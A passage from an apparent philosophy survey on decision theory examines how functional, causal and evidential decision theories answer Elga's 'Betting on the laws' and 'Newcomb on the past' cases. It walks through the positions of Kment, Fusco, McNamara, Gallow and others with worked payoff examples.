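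Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theory to experimental science to explain why that should matter if you could take the extra $1,000 once you have seen the million. If you test *acts* and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both always earns $1,000 more. If you test *theories*, by giving people different ones and letting the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends one box earn far more. Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which of these experiments matters. Weatherson exempts Levinstein and Soares from his objection for a related reason, since they don't claim to judge each choice only by its consequences. Schwarz does not exempt FDT. He says its defenders have no neutral argument for treating someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box as facing the same choice.

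Two papers suggest that judging decision theories by their results need not favour FDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, scores a theory by what would happen if you imposed it on a whole population, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is one he calls personal decision theory, which tells you to maximise your own counterfactual utility as you model it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) starts from the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, and most philosophers agree that you may as well smoke. The paper then changes the case step by step until it becomes Newcomb's problem. It argues that FDT should still recommend smoking when the lesion affects your decision rule instead of your desires. It also argues that, in its concrete version of Newcomb's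 problem, the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is as strong against FDT as it is against CDT.

Greene doesn't discuss anything like Elga's cases, but they make the experimental test harder to apply, because neither of the following experiments favours both Bet and Two-box. In the first, you assign people theories at random today. If D is true, the state of the world in 1900 determined those assignments too, so everyone you assign to raise her hand will find that H is true. In the second, you change someone's theory while holding the state of the world in 1900 fixed. She does better in "Newcomb on the past" by keeping her hand down, but your intervention has broken the laws, so in "Betting on the laws" she would be right to deny D.

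Still, Elga's result gives FDT's defenders a predictable loss that causalists can't blame on a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can say that two-boxers end up poor because the predictor rewards irrationality. In "Betting on the laws", nobody rewards or punishes you for the kind of person you are. If you are 90% sure of D, and people with your evidence are right 90% of the time, those who deny D will usually be wrong. A causalist who holds H fixed could still reply that she had no opportunity to say something true. If D is true and she denies it, H is false, and she can say that D would have been false if she had endorsed it. But D was true, and she only had to raise her hand to endorse it.

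None of this singles out FDT, since EDT and causal theories that hold the laws fixed also satisfy Bet.

### Which claim would FDT reject?

Elga doesn't mention FDT, so the answer has to be inferred from what its proponents say about how it works. According to *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), FDT calculates expected utility with the same formula as CDT but holds different things fixed. CDT holds fixed whatever your act doesn't influence, while FDT holds fixed whatever the output of your decision procedure doesn't influence, and FDT doesn't limit influence to causal influence. If FDT supposes in the same way in both of Elga's cases, it is a suppositional theory and must reject Bet or Two-box.

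Which one FDT rejects depends on whether H is among the things your procedure influences. If it is, FDT can hold the laws fixed, endorse D, and tell you to raise your hand in "Newcomb on the past" for a large enough M, so it rejects Two-box. You would expect one-boxers to give this answer, but the usual reason for one-boxing is that the predictor somehow responds to how you decide, and nothing in 1900 was responding to you. If the state of the world in 1900 does not depend on your procedure, FDT should hold it fixed, tell you to keep your hand down, and reject Bet. It would then tell you to bet against laws you believe in, as many versions of CDT do.

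A defender of FDT might say that your procedure's output doesn't affect how the particles were arranged in 1900, but does affect what that arrangement leads to, and so H depends on your procedure. Similarly, a computer program's output depends on the calculation it performs, though the calculation doesn't alter the code. But you could also state H by listing every arrangement that leads to a raised hand and saying that the particles were in one of them. That statement is true in exactly the same possible worlds as H, yet nothing in it seems to depend on your procedure. Elga's framework treats the two statements as one proposition with one probability, so a version of FDT that treated them differently would have to reject Suppositional.

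FDT might also escape by letting its supposition vary with the problem, which could make it a different kind of theory from those Elga rules out. A decision procedure takes your desires as input, and your desires differ between the two cases, so FDT's supposition concerns a different output in each. But to satisfy both Bet and Two-box, FDT would have to hold the laws fixed when you want to be right about D and the past fixed when you want H to be true. It is hard to see why your desires should change whether the laws or the past depend on your procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full version of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, that is, of what would follow if a procedure gave an output it cannot in fact give. Until there is such a theory, FDT has no settled answer to Elga's problem.

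## Which assumption could a causal decision theorist give up?

A causalist who keeps Two-box and a standard suppositional theory has to give up Bet, and so must explain why you might rightly bet against a theory you believe. Elga mentions two explanations. The first is that, if determinism is true, your choice causally influences which laws hold, an idea Adam Bales has some sympathy for. This is less strange on a Humean view, on which laws only summarise what happens, because your act is part of what happens. The second uses a theory, described by Christopher Hitchcock, that replaces causation with counterfactual dependence. You can then say that the laws would have been different if you had acted differently, even though your choice doesn't cause them.

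Either way, you keep your hand down in both of Elga's cases, which means denying D even if you are 90% sure of it. McNamara quotes an example from Cian Dorr that shows how odd it is to let the laws depend on everyday events. Frank, who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true, is debating Nancy, who thinks the law has exceptions. On the view that any change to the present would have required a small miracle, Nancy would have been right if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern.

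### Letting the past vary

Dorr holds the laws fixed instead. On his account, if you had acted differently, the large-scale history would have been the same, but its microscopic details would have been different all the way back. A decision theory that uses these counterfactuals satisfies Bet but not Two-box. It can still recommend taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because the money in the opaque box is part of the large-scale history that stays the same.

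Schwarz prefers this theory to EDT but doubts that it respects the reasons for being a causalist. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he points out that your act would not bring about the desirable past. It would have no good result, and performing it would have meant giving up something you wanted.

The theory also goes wrong in some bets about the past, as in Kment's bet on whether the laws and yesterday's actual state together necessitate that you keep your arm down. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) gives a simpler example. You are certain that the universe began in a particular state, c, and must take one of two bets.

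| | The universe began in c | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is obviously better, since you are certain of c. But if you take a, Dorr's counterfactuals imply that had you taken b, the universe would have begun differently and b would have paid $11. If you take b, you get $1, and a would have paid nothing. So b looks better whichever bet you expect to take. Dorr replies that you could face such a choice only in circumstances so outlandish that our intuitions about it deserve little trust. A causal decision theorist could use Elga's point about eccentric desires as a similar excuse for rejecting Two-box.

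### Kment's mixture of EDT and CDT

Kment also rejects Two-box, but he does so by changing how you evaluate an option. He thinks you should never consider possibilities in which the facts beyond your influence are other than you know them to be. You should also assess each option on the assumption that those facts allow you to take it. Given that assumption, you use EDT for the possibility that they determine whether you take the option, and CDT for the possibility that they don't:

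U(A) = P(determined) × EDT's value for A + P(not determined) × CDT's value for A

In the earlier example, you are 90% sure of D and equally likely to raise your hand or keep it down. Suppose nothing determines your act if D is false. To assess raising your hand, you set aside the 0.45 probability that D is true and determines that you keep it down. Of the remaining 0.55, D accounts for 0.45, so endorsing D is worth 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. By the same steps, denying D is worth about 0.18. In "Newcomb on the past", raising your hand is worth about $909,000 and keeping it down about $92,000.

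So Kment agrees with Bet here, but not always. He describes a case in which you are certain that exactly one of three messages is true. In terms of D, they are:

| Probability | Is D true? | What you will do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | D and the past determine that you deny D |
| 0.1 | Yes | D and the past determine that you endorse D |
| 0.3 | No | Nothing determines your act |

You are 70% sure of D. When you assess endorsing D, you set aside the first row, and the probability of D is 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. When you assess denying D, you set aside the second row, and the probability that D is false is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Kment therefore recommends denying D, and argues that this is plausible on reflection. But Elga's Bet applies whenever D is more likely than not, so Kment has to reject part of Bet as well as Two-box.

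His theory also recommends taking one box in an *ordinary* Newcomb problem if you are certain that the past and the laws determine your choice. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think there is a 50% chance that the million is there. If you are certain that past facts make your choice only 99.99% likely, taking two boxes is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000. If you become certain that they determine your choice completely, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking two is worth $11,000. Kment replies that this jump is unsurprising, because the probabilities that matter are conditional on your being able to take each option, and these jump too. This explains the jump, but it will do little to reassure a two-boxer who thinks the difference between 99.99% and certainty shouldn't matter so much.

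### Fusco: the prizes change what you believe

Fusco wants to keep both Bet and Two-box. She argues that you don't have to use the same probabilities in both cases, because learning the prizes can change what you expect to do, and therefore what you believe about H.

Her argument uses the familiar fact that, in CDT, an option's value can depend on how likely you think you are to take it. Suppose you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you are 75% sure that you'll stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But once you set off for Secaucus, you become more confident that the money is there, and eventually going looks better.

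The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that a rational agent should work through this feedback before acting. She raises the probability of any option that looks better than her current average, updates her beliefs about the prediction, and repeats this until nothing changes. If she starts at 75%, she ends up staying. Fusco prefers a more permissive rule that lets her choose any option that looks at least as good as the others once she is sure she will take it. Both staying and going pass this test.

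In a second problem, the prizes are different. Another predictor has paid $20 into your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus whatever she expected. This is a Newcomb problem, so you go, and you end up confident that she expected you to go. Your final beliefs therefore differ between the two problems, even though you started both with the same beliefs.

Fusco says that Elga's cases work in the same way. In "Betting on the laws", you can become confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that H is true. In "Newcomb on the past", you can become confident that you will keep it down, and therefore that H is false. Elga proves that nobody can justify both choices with the same *final* probabilities. Fusco argues that to refute CDT, Elga needs the stronger conclusion that nobody who *starts* with the same probabilities can rationally make both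 choices.

Someone might reply that you could face both problems at once, with one act and one set of final probabilities. Fusco treats this as a new problem with its own prizes. Suppose you are in "Newcomb on the past", with $1,000 for keeping your hand down. An eccentric offers you a further sum, k, if you raise your hand and D is true, or if you keep it down and D is false. Leaving out the million, which you get if H is true, the payoffs are:

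| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | k | $0 |
| Keep your hand down | $1,000 | $1,000 + k |

If k is $100, keeping your hand down pays $900 more if D is true and $1,100 more if it is false, so it still dominates and you should do it. If k is $2,000, raising your hand pays $1,000 more if D is true, and keeping it down pays $3,000 more if D is false. Neither option dominates, so a causalist can raise her hand without violating her principles. If D stays 90% likely whatever you do, raising your hand has an expected payoff $600 higher. Fusco concludes that you will get $1,000 or k, whichever is bigger, and be certain that you did better than you otherwise would have.

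But it is unclear what you would have got with your hand down. Suppose k is $2,000 and you have decided to raise your hand, so you expect D and H to be true. If H would still have been true with your hand down, D would have been false, and you would have won the eccentric's bet as well as the $1,000, for a total of $3,000 rather than $1,000. If instead D would still have been true, H would have been false, and you would have got only the $1,000 and lost the million. In that case you should also raise your hand when k is only $100, to get the million. Fusco's two verdicts seem to require holding D fixed when you think about the bet and H fixed when you think about the million.

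The same difficulty arises when you face Elga's cases separately. Suppose you have decided to raise your hand in "Betting on the laws". You are still 90% sure of D and are now 95% sure of H. Fusco holds that keeping your hand down is better in "Newcomb on the past" whatever you expect to do, so it must be better given these probabilities. That requires H to be at least 95% likely on the supposition that you keep your hand down. But H can be true with your hand down only if D is false, so on that supposition D is at least 95% likely to be false. Denying D is then a better bet than endorsing it, which is worth 0.9, so raising your hand fails Fusco's own test.

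Fusco's New Jersey problems don't have this difficulty because they never conflicted. At the original 75%, staying is already better in one and going in the other. Fusco argues that her theory need not say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and this is true when your winnings depend only on a prediction. But when they depend on D in one case and H in the other, it matters which you hold fixed. She has found a gap between Elga's proof and the conclusion that CDT fails, but to use it she also needs a method of supposition that differs between the two cases.

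### McNamara: what you hold fixed depends on the question

Elga considers a theory of this sort. Its defenders would have to explain how a decision determines what you hold fixed, and he thinks this would be especially hard for choices that combine the two cases.

McNamara proposes a rule for this, based on how counterfactuals work in conversation. It can be right to say that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons if he had fought in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the speakers have in mind modern weapons or those of Caesar's time. On McNamara's view, context makes certain questions salient, and you hold their true answers fixed when you imagine things going differently. In a decision, the possible answers must be outside your causal influence and compatible with every option. Each answer, together with an option, must also determine the outcome.

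In "Betting on the laws", the salient question is whether D is true, so you hold D fixed and endorse it. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the salient question is how much money the opaque box contains, so you hold that amount fixed and take both boxes.

In a bet on the past, you can ask whether H is true, or you can ask whether D is true and, if not, whether H is. The answer to either question settles the outcome of each act. This holds for the second question because if D is true, your act settles whether H is. You can't hold both answers fixed, since some combinations would rule out one of your options. McNamara therefore holds fixed only what the two questions have in common, which in this case is nothing. The probability that an outcome *would* follow an act is then its probability *given* the act, so his theory agrees with EDT. He applies this to Ahmed's bet on the past, but the same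 reasoning favours raising your hand in "Newcomb on the past".

So McNamara gives up Two-box even though he also abandons the assumption that there is a single way of supposing. His theory still recommends two-boxing in ordinary Newcomb problems, but this depends on which questions count as salient. Zach Barnett asked him why "Is the predictor accurate?" isn't also salient there. If it were, the theory would presumably recommend one box. McNamara replies that holding the predictor's accuracy fixed would mean letting the past vary with your choice, and that her accuracy plausibly depends causally on what you do.

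McNamara doesn't discuss Fusco's combined problem, but his rules seem to settle it. You can no longer work out what each option pays just from knowing whether H is true, because the eccentric's bet depends on D. The question is then whether D is true and, if not, whether H is, so you hold D fixed. In the earlier example, this makes raising your hand worth about $950,000 and keeping it down about $51,000, before counting the eccentric's money, so you should raise it whether the eccentric offers $2,000 or $100. McNamara can answer Elga's challenge about mixed choices, but only by giving up Two-box, which Elga thought a contextual theory might protect.

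### Holding both the laws and the past fixed

Gallow comes closer to giving causalists everything they want. He accepts that if you had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been the same. In a deterministic world, these two claims seem to imply that you would have acted just as you did. Gallow avoids this conclusion by rejecting the standard principle of counterfactual logic that if two claims would both have been true, anything they jointly entail would have been true too.

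Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how they influence one another. A correct model can include your choice along with either whether the laws hold or the universe's initial state. But no correct model includes all three, because you can't vary them independently. So his theory doesn't determine whether the laws *and* the past would both have stayed the same.

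This lets him recommend bet a in the example about c, and also in a similar bet on whether a miracle occurs. It should also let him recommend both Bet and Two-box, since the prizes depend only on D in one of Elga's cases and on H and your act in the other. But he may have no recommendation when the prizes depend on both D and H, as in the combined problem. You could value each prize separately and add the results, though Gallow doesn't propose this. Raising your hand would then be worth $600 more with a $2,000 bet and $920 less with a $100 bet, which gives the verdicts Fusco wanted. However, this method wouldn't work for a prize you receive only if D and H are both true.

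Other theories also reject Suppositional. Williamson and Sandgren consider letting you imagine impossible worlds, in which you act differently even though the laws and the past rule that out. Elga mentions Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which satisfies both Bet and Two-box but faces counterexamples of its own. Kment rejects it for that reason.

### Denying that you have a real decision to make

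James Joyce responds that if D is true, one of your options is impossible for you, though you don't know which. As Kment and Fusco understand him, you have no real choice if D is true, so you should compare your options only on the assumption that D is false. This favours keeping your hand down in "Newcomb on the past". It would also favour denying D in "Betting on the laws", however confident you are that D is true. Elga instead takes Joyce's response to mean that the causal dominance argument doesn't apply to "Newcomb on the past", which would be a reason to reject Two-box.

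Kment asks why the past and the laws couldn't determine your act *by* determining that you genuinely decide to perform it. He also describes a bet in which you are nearly certain that determinism is true and ignoring determinism looks reckless.

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

If you consider only the second column, you should bet against determinism to gain a dollar, although you are nearly certain to lose a million.

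Williamson and Sandgren suggest that "Betting on the laws" isn't a genuine decision because no suitable set of dependency hypotheses is independent of what you do. Elga notes that they rule out only some of the possible sets, but he thinks the others are unlikely to do better, because nobody who thinks D more likely than not can hold both D and H fixed.

Schwarz is tempted by the view that there is no fact about what you should do in either case. He suggests that the kind of supposition his preferred version of CDT uses may be undefined for the propositions that matter here. He would then not have to recommend betting against D, but he couldn't recommend betting on it either, even though he shares the intuition behind Bet.
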